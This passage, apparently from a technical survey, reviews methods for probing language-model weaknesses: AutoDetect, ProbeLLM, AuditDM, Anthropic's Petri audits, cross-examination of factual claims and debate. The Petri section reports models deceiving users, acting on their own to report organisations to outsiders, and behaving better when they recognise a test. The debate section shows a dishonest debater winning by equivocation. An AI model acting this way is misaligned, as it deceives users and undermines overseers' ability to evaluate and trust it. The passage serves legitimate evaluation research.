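AutoDetect's gain on IFEval was 10.2 points. If GPT-4 also wrote the answers to the Self-Instruct questions, then any such data would have given roughly 3.4 of those points, and the other 6.8 come from the choice of questions. Cheng and colleagues say they trained with the same settings for every method, but they don't say which model wrote the Self-Instruct answers. In the original version of Self-Instruct, a model writes both the questions and the answers. If a weaker model than GPT-4 wrote the answers here, the 6.8 points partly reflect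 the better answers in AutoDetect's data.

A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of targeting. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama2-7b-Chat once on data from a search for its own weaknesses and once on data from a search for GPT-3.5-turbo's weaknesses. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers in both cases. Llama2-7b-Chat improved more with the data from its own search. This suggests that targeting helps, although the questions aimed at GPT-3.5-turbo may also have been too hard for a much weaker model to learn from.

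A high ISR doesn't guarantee that questions will be useful for training. On instruction following, OPRO and PAIR both found failures at a higher rate than AutoDetect, but training on their questions helped less. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since both methods kept finding the same few weaknesses. They measured repetition with BLEU-4, which counts the short word sequences that questions share. On instruction following, AutoDetect scored 0.25, OPRO 0.41 and PAIR 0.45, where lower means more varied. Variety explains the coding results less well. OPRO's coding questions were more varied than AutoDetect's by this measure (0.38 against 0.46), but training on them produced the smallest gain.

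Each repeat of the cycle helped less. Llama2-13b-Chat started at 34.3 percent on IFEval and gained 9.0 points in the first round, 2.1 in the second and 1.7 in the third. A new search after the training still had an overall ISR of 43.4 percent, down from 50.2. The rate for scenario simulation halved, from 64.4 to 32.2 percent, while the rate for text format fell only from 65.6 to 57.8. A search that adapts to the target tends to find whatever weaknesses remain, so ISR can stay high even as the model improves.

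The method is also limited because its agents must be stronger than the target. Cheng and colleagues restricted the coding task to Python so that GPT-4 would write correct problems, but human annotators still rejected about 13 percent of a sample of its reference answers. A model that examined itself might also overrate its own answers. Later systems deal with this limit by giving the examiner tools, training it, or having people choose what to test.

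### ProbeLLM: grouping failures into patterns

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) criticizes AutoDetect for relying on questions and reference answers that nothing outside GPT-4 has checked, and for collecting failed questions without identifying what they have in common. The paper's system, ProbeLLM, lets the model that writes the questions run Python code and search the web, so it can compute or look up an answer instead of relying on memory. ProbeLLM uses only questions with a definite answer, but a language model still makes the final comparison between the target's answer and the reference.

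AutoDetect starts from questions that the target has already failed, usually from a benchmark, and builds a tree in which each new question is based on an earlier one. It generates new questions in two ways. In a *macro* step, it groups the existing questions by topic, shows the generator a typical question from each group and asks for one on a different topic. In a *micro* step, it makes a small change to one question, such as replacing a name or a quantity, to see whether the failure recurs.

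ProbeLLM has to divide a fixed number of attempts between promising questions and neglected ones. It uses a standard rule from tree search, the upper confidence bound. From a question $u$, it moves to the follow-up question $v$ with the highest value of

$$\hat p(v)+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}}.$$

Here $N$ counts how often the search has passed through a question, $\hat p(v)$ is the share of those attempts that produced a failure, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the search favours questions it has tried less often. Suppose $u$ has a count of 12 and two follow-ups, A and B. The search has tried A ten times with six failures, and B twice with one failure. With $\beta=0.5$, A scores 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85 and B scores 0.50 + 0.56 = 1.06, so the search goes to B despite its lower failure rate. With $\beta=0.1$ it would go to A. The same rule decides between macro and micro steps.

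After the search, ProbeLLM groups the failures into *failure modes*, recurring patterns of error. GPT-5.2 first describes what went wrong in each case, because grouping by question alone would mostly sort the failures by subject. A clustering program then groups the failures by the similarity of their questions and descriptions combined. Finally, a language model describes each cluster, using a few typical failures and some from the edge of the cluster, each paired with a similar question that the target model got right. The pairs are meant to prevent overly broad descriptions, such as "cannot do percentages" for a model that fails on compound interest but succeeds on simple interest.

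Huang and colleagues ran 100 attempts on each of five benchmarks for 12 models, with GPT-5.2 as both question writer and judge. GPT-oss-20b failed 31 to 46 percent of the questions and Llama-3.1-8B failed 71 to 90 percent, though this measure has the same limits as ISR. The failures of Llama-3.1-8B on the original benchmarks formed only 4 clusters, averaging 60 cases each, whereas the failures found by ProbeLLM formed 19 clusters of about 13 cases. Models with higher error rates also had more clusters, with a correlation of 0.86, partly because the number of attempts was fixed and a model that failed more often supplied more cases to cluster.

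ProbeLLM also beat AutoDetect on Llama-3.1-8B. On questions derived from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, the model failed 90 percent of ProbeLLM's questions and 46 percent of AutoDetect's. On questions derived from MMLU, it failed 86 and 67 percent. The comparison was uneven, though. Huang and colleagues built their own version of AutoDetect, which started from benchmark questions, wrote three questions for each suspected weakness and stopped after at most three rounds, while the original takes ten search steps per knowledge point. They started ProbeLLM from known failures, and they offer the result only as a point of reference.

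More surprisingly, all four targets in this test failed more often when a weaker model wrote the questions. GPT-5.2 failed an average of 32 percent of the questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 46 percent of those written by the considerably weaker Llama-3.3-70B. Perhaps tools allow a weaker model to write questions that it couldn't answer unaided. The weaker model may also have written more ambiguous questions and more wrong reference answers, both of which would look like failures by the target. Human raters found about 94 percent of a sample of ProbeLLM's questions answerable, but Huang and colleagues don't report separate ratings for each question writer.

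Newer models had fewer and narrower weaknesses. GPT-3.5-turbo failed 75 percent of ProbeLLM's questions, and its failures formed 16 clusters, while GPT-5.2 failed 29 percent, with 5 clusters. One of GPT-5.2's clusters was about hyperfine splitting, a detail of a laboratory technique for studying unpaired electrons. Training on the failures helped, but the gains peaked at 150 to 200 examples and then fell. Huang and colleagues suspect the extra examples were too similar, which would fit what happened when Llama2 trained on OPRO's repetitive questions.

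### AuditDM: training the auditor

AutoDetect and ProbeLLM leave the examiner's parameters unchanged and record their findings about the target in a list or a tree. *Differences That Matter* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) trains the examiner itself. Its system, AuditDM, uses a fairly small model, Gemma3-4B, as the auditor to test models that answer questions about images. Given an image, the auditor can write a question, describe a changed version for an image generator to draw, or give an editing command such as removing an object.

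The auditor earns a reward of 1 when the target's answer differs in meaning from the answer that a group of reference models agree on, and 0 otherwise. No human labels are necessary, on two assumptions: a question on which the reference models agree is probably a sensible one, and the target is seldom right when all the others are wrong. Training uses reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. The particular method, GRPO, compares several outputs for the same input by computing

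$$\hat A_k=\frac{s_k-\text{mean}(s)}{\text{std}(s)},$$

where $s_k$ is the reward for output $k$. If one question out of four gets a different answer from the target, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The successful question gets +1.73 and the others −0.58 each, so training makes questions like the successful one more likely. If all four succeed or all four fail, the auditor learns nothing from them.

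Liu and colleagues compared the trained auditor with the same model before training, over 20,000 attempts on PaliGemma2-3B. The untrained auditor was told to write questions and make changes that would be difficult for vision models, and it exposed an error in 21.4 percent of attempts. The trained auditor exposed an error in 91.1 percent, with a prompt that didn't mention difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 supplied the correct answers, and people settled the cases where the two models disagreed.

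The 91.1 percent may be somewhat too high. Liu and colleagues separately checked 1,000 generated cases in which the target and the reference models disagreed. The target was wrong in 81.3 percent, both answers were defensible in 11.5 percent, and the image did not contain the answer in 7.2 percent. If those proportions also held in the main test, the auditor exposed a real error in at most about 81 percent of its attempts. Even so, training the auditor clearly made a large difference.

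AuditDM's auditor can also ask a revealing question without being able to answer it, because the reference models determine what counts as right. It therefore doesn't need to know more than the target. With only 4 billion parameters, it found weaknesses in a 28-billion-parameter version of PaliGemma2. That version was worse than the 3-billion-parameter one at counting and recognising colours, and more prone to describing things that weren't there. However, the auditor earns no reward for a mistake that the target shares with all the reference models, so it isn't trained to find such mistakes.

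Liu and colleagues also ran a control that helps show whether targeting matters. They fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on AuditDM's data and, separately, on the same starting images without AuditDM. Where an image had no question, the untrained model supplied one. The control raised scores on five of eight benchmarks, by at most 2.0 points, and lowered them on the other three. AuditDM's data raised scores on all eight. On MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, the score rose from 67.6 to 75.0 with AuditDM's data and to 69.6 with the control. More training on the same images therefore explains only a small part of the gain. The control doesn't separate the effect of the auditor's questions from that of its new images, which took most of the computing time. Training the auditor took 29 hours on 16 H100 processors, and generating the data took another 63.

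### Petri: testing conduct instead of answers

AI companies use a similar arrangement to look for deception and other harmful conduct, for which no reference answer exists. *Petri* (2025), an open-source tool from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses language models as auditor, target and judge. A researcher describes a situation to test in a *seed instruction*. In one example, an AI adviser at a wealth management firm finds files showing that its instructions will change the next day to favour high-risk investments. The auditor plays the users and invents the tools and files over many turns of conversation. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach, or write the beginning of the target's reply. The judge quotes the important passages of the transcript and scores it on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user and self-preservation.

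People do more of the work in Anthropic's audits than in AutoDetect, where GPT-4 decides what to test. Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios but good at varying ones that people had written. Early auditor models asked leading questions, gave up after one refusal or kept pressing the target until it misbehaved. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes lost track of its role as auditor, and in about 10 percent of transcripts it confused its role with the target's.

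In a first trial, five models took turns as auditor and judge for 14 targets and 111 seed instructions, which produced 2,775 scores per target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were roughly tied as the safest on most dimensions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for deceiving users without being asked to. As with ISR, the absolute scores mean little, because they depend on which situations the researchers chose to include. They also depend on the judge. GPT-5 rated several OpenAI models as better behaved than the other judges did, and when a judge scored the same transcript twice, the two scores typically correlated at only 0.75 to 0.85.

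Researchers can use Petri's transcripts to come up with explanations and then test them. Some models, when told to act on their own, reported their organisation's apparent wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic's researchers read transcripts of these cases, listed four possible causes and varied each in turn. The model's degree of independence and the leadership's involvement both substantially affected reporting. Some models tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, even though the files described this as harmless, so they were apparently responding partly to how the story was structured.

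Such stories can also reveal that the model is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, which would make the audit understate the model's problems. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), another model checks each of the auditor's moves and requests a rewrite if it looks unrealistic. The researchers also made the seed instructions more believable and added 70 new ones, for a total of 181. On Claude models, the more realistic seeds alone reduced the rate at which targets said they were being tested by a median of 21.7 percent, the checking model alone by 37.2 percent, and the two together by 47.3 percent. These figures cover only suspicions that a model stated. The added realism also made some of the temptations less obvious, and several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. When Anthropic read the transcripts, it found that some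 models had probably missed the opportunity to misbehave.

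## How does cross-examination expose a false claim?

Unlike AutoDetect, cross-examination has no reference answers, so the examiner can only check a claim against the examinee's other answers.

Cross-examination assumes that a false claim is more likely than a true one to conflict with the model's other answers. True statements never contradict one another, but a false claim can contradict related facts that the model has learned correctly. In one test, GPT-3 served as both examiner and examinee for the claim that the composer Igor Stravinsky was born in Zagreb. When asked where Stravinsky was born, the examinee correctly answered Oranienbaum, Russia.

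When the claim and a later answer conflict, the later answer may be the false one. A rejection is therefore only evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its weight:

$$\frac{P(\text{false}\mid \text{rejected})}{P(\text{true}\mid \text{rejected})}=\frac{P(\text{false})}{P(\text{true})}\times\frac{P(\text{rejected}\mid\text{false})}{P(\text{rejected}\mid\text{true})}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the examiner rejects 70 percent of false claims and 10 percent of true ones, a ratio of 7. If one claim in five is false, a rejection raises the odds that the claim is false from 1:4 to 7:4, a probability of 64 percent. If the examiner rejected true and false claims equally often, a rejection would not change the odds.

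### The examination, step by step

1. The examinee answers a question in the form of a claim. In the earlier example, which comes from the first version of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, the claim is that the Greek god of marriage is Hera.
2. The examiner receives the claim and writes its opening questions. It asks who the Greek god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife is, whether Hera is associated with marriage and whether any other gods are. The examinee names Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and Hera as Zeus's wife and the goddess of marriage, and adds Aphrodite, Eros and Harmonia.
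3. The examiner reads the answers and says whether it has follow-up questions. If it does, it asks them and reads the new answers. This repeats until the examiner has no more questions, up to a maximum of five turns. Here it asks once for more about Hymenaeus.
4. The examiner gives its verdict, "correct" or "incorrect". It calls the claim about Hera incorrect because the god of marriage is Hymenaeus.

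The contradiction in this example is weaker than it looks. The examinee also said that Hera is the goddess of marriage, so the claim is wrong only if "god" means a male god. The published version of the paper has a better example, the claim that Augustus was the first Roman emperor with a beard. The examinee says that beards were uncommon among emperors and that no known portrait shows Augustus with one. The examiner rejects the claim although neither player names the first bearded emperor, so cross-examination can reject a claim without finding the right answer.

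The examinee has its claim and its previous answers in front of it throughout, which probably makes it easier to keep its story straight.

### How well did it work?

Cohen and colleagues tested three pairings: ChatGPT examining itself, GPT-3 examining itself, and ChatGPT examining LLaMA-7B. LLaMA-7B did not work well as an examiner. The claims came from 1,000 random questions in each of four datasets. LAMA has sentences with a missing fact, TriviaQA has trivia questions, Natural Questions has questions from real users, and PopQA has questions about single facts, often about obscure subjects. A program searched each claim for the dataset's answer, and the researchers checked by hand the claims it marked as wrong.

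They reported precision, the share of rejected claims that were really false, and recall, the share of false claims that the examiner rejected. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

The researchers compared cross-examination with four simpler methods. In the first, they asked the model "Are you sure?" after its claim. In the second, they told it to answer "I don't know" if it was unsure. The third added worked examples to that instruction, some of which had "Don't know" as the answer. The fourth multiplied the probabilities of the tokens in the answer and rejected the claim if the product fell below a threshold tuned on training data. The researchers used only the first two with ChatGPT, because OpenAI did not provide its token probabilities and the model often misinterpreted the worked examples.

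The table shows the F1 scores. In the three-run vote, the examiner questions the same claim three times and rejects it if at least two of the verdicts are rejections. The "reject all" column shows the F1 of a program that calls every claim false, calculated from the share of false claims. For ChatGPT's single run on Natural Questions, Cohen and colleagues report an F1 of 77.7, but their precision of 74.5 and recall of 74.9 give 74.7, so the table uses 74.7.

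| Examinee and question set | False claims (%) | Reject all | Best simpler method | No follow-ups | One run | Three-run vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, LAMA | 19.1 | 32.1 | 50.7 | 75.1 | 76.7 | 80.8 |
| ChatGPT, TriviaQA | 22.8 | 37.1 | 56.2 | 75.5 | 76.8 | 82.6 |
| ChatGPT, Natural Questions | 46.7 | 63.7 | 61.6 | 73.4 | 74.7 | 79.1 |
| ChatGPT, PopQA | 54.4 | 70.5 | 65.2 | 77.4 | 80.2 | 85.4 |
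| GPT-3, LAMA | 20.2 | 33.6 | 56.2 | 73.7 | 74.1 | 79.3 |
| GPT-3, TriviaQA | 25.8 | 41.0 | 60.1 | 71.1 | 72.1 | 77.2 |
| GPT-3, Natural Questions | 49.9 | 66.6 | 63.4 | 68.3 | 68.5 | 78.0 |
| GPT-3, PopQA | 56.1 | 71.9 | 64.9 | 68.3 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| LLaMA-7B, LAMA | 46.1 | 63.1 | 64.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 78.1 |
| LLaMA-7B, TriviaQA | 51.6 | 68.1 | 68.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 | 78.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, Natural Questions | 66.2 | 79.7 | 63.9 | 70.7 | 71.7 | 78.7 |
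| LLaMA-7B, PopQA | 75.1 | 85.8 | 58.6 | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.5 |

Cross-examination beat the simpler methods in every row, mostly because it caught more of the false claims. GPT-3 withdrew only 18 to 23 percent of its false claims when asked if it was sure, whereas a single cross-examination rejected 65 to 70 percent. Cohen and colleagues highlight two results from the three-run vote. ChatGPT scored 85.4 on PopQA, where the simpler methods scored at most 65.2, and GPT-3 scored 77.2 on TriviaQA, where they scored at most 60.1.

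The PopQA comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because rejecting every claim would have scored 70.5. On Natural Questions and PopQA, rejecting every claim scores higher than all the simpler methods for all three models, and higher than cross-examination for LLaMA-7B. When most claims are false, a detector can get a high F1 by rejecting freely. The LAMA and TriviaQA results for ChatGPT and GPT-3 are better evidence, since at most about a quarter of those claims were false.

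The likelihood ratio avoids this problem. On LAMA, ChatGPT rejected 70.7 percent of its false claims and 2.9 percent of its true ones in a single run, a ratio of about 24. On PopQA, GPT-3 rejected 69.1 percent of its false claims but also 28.7 percent of its true ones, a ratio of 2.4, so a rejection raised the probability that a claim was false from 56 to about 75 percent. The premise seems to hold best when the model knows the subject. A model that knows little about an obscure film may give confused answers about it even when its original claim was right.

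Some claims were rejected without a contradiction. Cohen and colleagues counted a claim as rejected when the examiner gave no clear verdict, which happened in 14.8 percent of ChatGPT's examinations of itself. The published rates imply that ChatGPT rejected about 33 percent of its claims overall, so unclear verdicts could account for up to 45 percent of its rejections. For GPT-3 the same calculation gives about 27 percent. There may be good reason to doubt a claim that gets an unclear verdict, but the verdict doesn't show a contradiction.

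Giving the examinee outside information made the verdicts more reliable. Cohen and colleagues supplied GPT-3 with three Wikipedia passages for each of the Natural Questions, which raised the share of its claims that were correct from 50.1 to 66.4 percent. Precision rose from 79.3 to 87.5 percent, while recall fell slightly, from 76.8 to 75.7 percent. These figures imply that the examiner wrongly rejected about 5 percent of true claims, down from 20 percent.

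### How many calls did each method make?

A call is one request to a model. The token-probability method needs no extra calls, because the probabilities come with the claim. "Are you sure?" needs one extra call, and so does each version of "I don't know", which repeats the question with the extra instructions.

Cross-examination needs far more calls. When ChatGPT examined itself, it went through an average of 1.9 rounds of follow-up questions. That implies about 6.8 calls to the examiner: one for the opening questions, 2.9 to ask whether it had more questions, 1.9 to get those questions and one for the verdict. The examinee needed another 2.9 calls if it answered each batch of questions together, or 7.0 if it answered them one at a time. The total is roughly 10 to 14 calls per claim, compared with an estimated 8 to 12 for GPT-3 and 9 to 13 for the pairing with LLaMA-7B. The vote triples these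 numbers, to between 24 and 41 calls per claim. None of the simpler methods was allowed a comparable number of calls.

The experiment also lacks a control in which the examiner gives its verdict without asking any questions. A model asked "Are you sure?" has to defend its own claim, while the examiner receives the claim as someone else's, and GPT-3 was even instructed to prove the claim wrong. The relabelling experiments of Chen, Su and colleagues suggest that a model may object more readily to a statement simply because it appears to come from elsewhere. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the examiner really uses the answers to reach its verdict.

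### Do the follow-up questions help?

Cohen and colleagues also tested the method without follow-up questions, so that the examiner gave its verdict after the opening round. They report a large drop for GPT-3, from 78 to 68.3 on Natural Questions and from 77.2 to 71.1 on TriviaQA, and conclude that follow-up questions are important.

However, the 78 and the 77.2 are scores from the three-run vote. A single run with follow-ups scored 68.5 on Natural Questions, only 0.2 points more than a run without them. Removing the follow-ups raised recall there from 66.6 to 70.1 but lowered precision from 70.5 to 66.6. Across all twelve rows of the table, follow-ups improved a single run by an average of 1.4 points, and the vote added another 5.2.

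Cohen and colleagues don't say whether the version without follow-ups used one run or three, but it may make no difference. The three runs in the vote differed because the examiner sampled its follow-up questions at random. Without follow-ups, and with everything else fixed, all three runs would be identical, so the vote would give the same verdict as a single run. The reported drop of almost ten points therefore comes from losing both the follow-ups and the vote, but mostly the vote.

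Follow-up questions may still help by making the three runs differ. Sampling different opening questions might produce the same variety with less computation, but Cohen and colleagues did not try that.

### How the examiners questioned

To see where the verdicts came from, Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations, half by ChatGPT and half by GPT-3, with equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts. The examiners had received no instructions about how to question, but several strategies recurred:

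- In about 60 percent of examinations, the examiner turned the claim back into a question. For the claim that the first *Fast and Furious* film came out in 2001, it asked for the year of release.
- In about half, it repeated an earlier question in similar or different words, which can expose an examinee that changes its answer.
- It often asked about things that must be true if the claim is. For the claim that Ben Affleck directed *The Town*, it asked whether he was known for directing any films. This happened in 87.5 percent of ChatGPT's correct detections and 70 percent of GPT-3's.
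- ChatGPT broke the claim into smaller questions in about 75 percent of its examinations, GPT-3 in only 10 percent. For a claim about the second oldest of four siblings, ChatGPT asked for their birth order and their ages. Cohen and colleagues suspect that this habit explains why ChatGPT was the better examiner.
- In about 30 percent, it asked for evidence or documents.

Asking for evidence is probably the weakest strategy, because the examinee answers from memory and can make up a source as easily as a fact. In one examination, the examiner, ChatGPT, asked for proof that Lee Daniels produced the film *Precious*. The examinee replied that Daniels had said so in several interviews, but didn't identify any of them. It also falsely said that he had won the Academy Award for Best Picture for the film. The examiner accepted the original claim, which was true, but did not notice that the one about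 the award was false.

The right verdict can also be unclear. ChatGPT claimed that the Irish songwriter Ben Findon wrote "I'm in the Mood for Dancing". Under questioning, it named two co-writers and called Findon British, so the examiner rejected the claim. The first version of the paper describes the claim as correct, which would make the rejection a mistake. The published version describes it as partly correct and counts the rejection as a success.

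### When false answers agree

The method's main weakness is that false answers can support one another. In about 80 percent of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had given at least one other false answer during questioning. It had done so in only about half of the cases where the examiner caught the false claim. In the rest of those cases, the examinee's answers under questioning were apparently all correct, and they revealed that its original claim was false.

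This suggests that cross-examination mostly catches errors that conflict with something the model has learned. Cohen and colleagues found further support for this when they told the models to give deliberately wrong answers, such as that Fontenay is in Antarctica, and then cross-examined those claims. ChatGPT rejected 84 to 98 percent of these false claims in a single run, compared with 71 to 77 percent of its genuine mistakes. A model that can invent a wrong answer on request has often learned the right one, or at least enough to identify the invented one as absurd.

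Cross-examination missed, for example, ChatGPT's false claim that an octahedron has eight vertices, when it has six. Under questioning, the examinee correctly said that an octahedron has eight triangular faces and 12 edges, but repeated that it has eight vertices and added that three edges meet at each. Three edges at each of eight vertices would make 24 edge-ends, or 12 edges, as the examinee had said. Eight triangles also have 24 corners, enough for three at each of eight vertices. The false answers passed both checks, and the examiner accepted the claim.

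The examiner could still have caught the error. For any solid of this kind, the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces must equal 2, but here it is 8 − 12 + 8 = 4. The examinee also said that some of the vertices lie at the centres of the faces, which makes no sense if three edges meet at every vertex. The failure was therefore partly the examiner's, since a stronger one might have noticed the contradiction. But no examiner can find a contradiction among false answers that are all consistent with each other.

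Later work measured a simpler form of the problem, in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They take the model's most likely answer, sample 15 more, and count the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers mean the same thing and are wrong. In tests on nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly as the models grew, while other errors became much rarer. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors may therefore be ones that repeated sampling can't detect.

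Tan and colleagues tested several error detectors on ordinary and self-consistent errors. They measured the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher error score than a randomly chosen right answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector based on how much the sampled answers vary scored 0.82 to 0.92 on ordinary errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The drop follows almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors, since a detector that relies on variation can't flag answers that don't vary.

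When the model judged whether its own answer was true, its score fell from between 0.67 and 0.85 on ordinary errors to between 0.53 and 0.75 on self-consistent ones. A small classifier that reads the model's internal activations scored higher on self-consistent errors, at 0.75 to 0.86 when trained and tested on the same dataset, though it too did better on ordinary errors. The activations therefore contain some information about self-consistent errors that is missing from the model's sampled answers. Adding activations from a different model improved detection further, because two models seldom share the same self-consistent errors.

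Tan and colleagues repeated the same question, whereas an examiner asks different ones, so their results don't show that cross-examination would fail on self-consistent errors. A model might say every time that Stravinsky was born in Zagreb and still say that his home town was in Russia. The octahedron is a harder case because the examinee's other answers changed to fit the claim.

A model can also be inconsistent about things it gets right. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) found over 50 percent inconsistency across different prompts on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, a test of medical answers. They conclude that existing techniques for detecting hallucinations (false or misleading statements) detect consistency rather than correctness. They also found that giving a model retrieved documents can introduce new inconsistencies, so GPT-3's benefit from Wikipedia passages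 may not extend to every setting.

### Cross-examination in AI safety debate

AI safety researchers had used cross-examination before, for a different purpose. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge. Two agents take turns making short statements about a question, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one agent can win, so each has a reason to point out the other's errors. The researchers hoped that a person could judge such a debate even when the question was too hard for that person to answer directly.

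In 2019, a team at OpenAI tested the idea with human debaters and found that a dishonest player could win by shifting between two meanings of a word. Suppose the player claims that there are five prime numbers between 0 and 10, with three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent challenges the first count, the player lists 2, 3 and 5. If the opponent challenges the second, the player lists 5 and 7. Each list looks correct alone because "between" includes 5 both times, but the total counts 5 twice, and there are only four primes.

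To solve this, the team let each debater question an earlier version of the opponent and quote the reply to the judge. The honest player can ask the earlier version whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the answer is yes, the two lists overlap and the total is wrong. If it is no, the second list loses a number. The earlier version has not seen how the debate continued, so it can't choose the meaning that suits the argument now. The dishonest player has to settle on one meaning from the start or risk openly contradicting itself.

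In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, debate lets a judge with limited time decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions may be far too long for anyone to read in full. The debaters can question each other about any part of such a solution, and inconsistent answers reveal a false one.

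In Cohen and colleagues' method, the examinee sees its claim and its earlier answers, so the method lacks the main safeguard of the debate rule. But that rule guards against an opponent that chooses its words to win, while this examinee has no incentive to deceive the examiner. Its contradictions come from gaps in its knowledge.

In debate's version of the octahedron problem, a dishonest debater can present a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find. Cross-examination makes the dishonest debater stick to the argument, but it doesn't help the honest debater find the flaw if every part anyone checks is consistent with the rest.

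### Cross-Examiner: questioning an explanation

Cross-examination can also test the reasons a model gives for an answer. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a multiple-choice question, the model's answer and the model's explanation. The system writes yes-or-no questions about the explanation, together with the replies a consistent model would give. If the model replies differently, the system reports an inconsistency.

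Cohen and colleagues' examiner can ask anything, whereas Cross-Examiner follows a fixed procedure. It breaks the question and the explanation into short statements, each with a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "Jewish person – was – donating items". It then searches for combinations of statements that mention one of the possible answers. It looks first for a chain, in which the question links an answer to something and the explanation draws a conclusion from that. If it finds none, it looks for two statements about the same answer, one from the question and one from the explanation, and then for single statements. A language model turns the statements it finds into a question.

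In one example, a Jewish person at a charity dinner donates items for auction, a Sikh person hands out flyers, and the question is who is giving. The model answers that it is the Sikh person, but its explanation is that the Jewish person was donating, "so they are giving items". Cross-Examiner generates a question about whether the fact that the Jewish person was donating items implies that they are giving items, and the expected reply is yes. It also generates a question about whether donating items is giving, and the expected reply is no. These replies conflict because the model's explanation conflicts with its answer. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't detect this kind of inconsistency, even though it is the most obvious fault in the example.

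Eight annotators rated questions about 20 explanations written by one model, Flan-UL2. A question got the top rating if it could reveal a contradiction and came with the right expected reply. The best version of Cross-Examiner earned the top rating for 45.0 percent of the questions it attempted, compared with 38.3 percent for the best version that used only a language model. With two or three questions per explanation, these percentages represent about 18 of 40 questions and 23 of 60, and the difference is too small to mean much.

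Cross-Examiner did have an advantage, because its failures were easier to spot. In 30 percent of attempts it produced no usable question or no expected reply, and a program can discard these cases. About 64 percent of the remaining questions got the top rating, compared with 41 percent for the language model alone. The researchers chose the best version of each method using the same 20 explanations, so both figures are probably somewhat too high. Asking for three questions per explanation instead of one raised the average failure rate across all versions of Cross-Examiner from 27.5 percent to 52.2 percent.

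These ratings measure the quality of the questions, not how often they exposed a real inconsistency. Villa and colleagues also distinguish consistency from faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it gives the factors that led to the answer. A model that chose an answer because of a stereotype could give a different reason and defend it consistently through every follow-up question.

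## Are generator, critic and examiner the same roles in all three?

The three methods share a loop, but the players in it have different jobs, as a comparison on six points makes clear.

| | SPIN | AutoDetect | Cross-examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks? | The new version of the model, as critic | GPT-4, as several agents | The examiner |
| Whom does it attack? | The previous version, as generator | The target model | The examinee |
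| Do they swap roles? | Yes, between rounds | No | No, though one model can play both parts |
| What can each side see? | Generator: the prompt. Critic: the prompt, the reference answer and the old answer | Target: the question. Agents, between them: past questions, scores and failures | Examinee: its claim, the questions and its earlier answers. Examiner: the claim and all the answers |
| What counts as a win? | The reference answer becomes more probable relative to the old answer | The answer scores three or less | The examiner rejects the claim |
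| Which parameters change? | The new version's | None in the search; the target's if researchers fine-tune it later | None |

The word "critic" fits SPIN only loosely, because its critic scores answers instead of writing criticism. Each score is calculated from two probabilities, and Chen and colleagues call this kind of self-assessment implicit. Nobody could tell from the score that the percentages in the Southampton answer were made up. The score also covers the whole answer, so two answers can score differently because of their tone or length as well as their facts. At the end of the round, the critic becomes the next generator.

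AutoDetect's agents write down what they find, but the target model can't respond to those findings. It receives each question with no indication that it is being tested for weaknesses, and it doesn't see its score or the reference answer. It therefore can't dispute a wrong reference answer or get an ambiguous question clarified.

In cross-examination the examinee does reply, but its prompt only asks it to answer some questions about its claim, not to win. In one examination by Cohen and colleagues, GPT-3 had correctly claimed that Cristiano Ronaldo joined Manchester United in 2003. When the examiner asked which club Ronaldo joined that year, the examinee named Sporting CP, the club he was leaving. Asked for proof, it replied that Sporting had released official documents confirming the transfer, and the examiner rejected the claim. A model prompted to win would be unlikely to invent evidence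 against its own true claim. Cohen and colleagues found at least one wrong reply in 45 percent of the examinations that ended with the rejection of a true claim.

### What "adversarial" means in each method

Researchers use "adversarial" for players with opposed rewards, for players with opposed instructions, and sometimes for any search for errors.

In theory, SPIN's generator and critic have opposed rewards, but the generator writes all its answers before the critic's training begins, so it can't react to anything the critic learns. The update that makes the model a better critic is also meant to make it a better generator. Both versions of the model work from ordinary user prompts, so neither is instructed to oppose the other.

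The most accurate description of AutoDetect is "a search for errors". Only GPT-4 is instructed to work against the other model, by writing questions on which the target will score low. It gains nothing when it succeeds, and its parameters stay the same however many failures it finds. The target has no instruction to resist and would presumably give the same answers if the questions came from a benchmark. If researchers then fine-tune the target on GPT-4's reference answers, GPT-4 also becomes the target's teacher.

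Cross-examination is also one-sided, even when GPT-3 was the examiner and had a more hostile prompt, because the examinee was not told to defend its claim. Neither model received a reward.

None of the three methods has been tested against an opponent that gains by hiding its mistakes, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well they would work against one.

### One mistake in three methods

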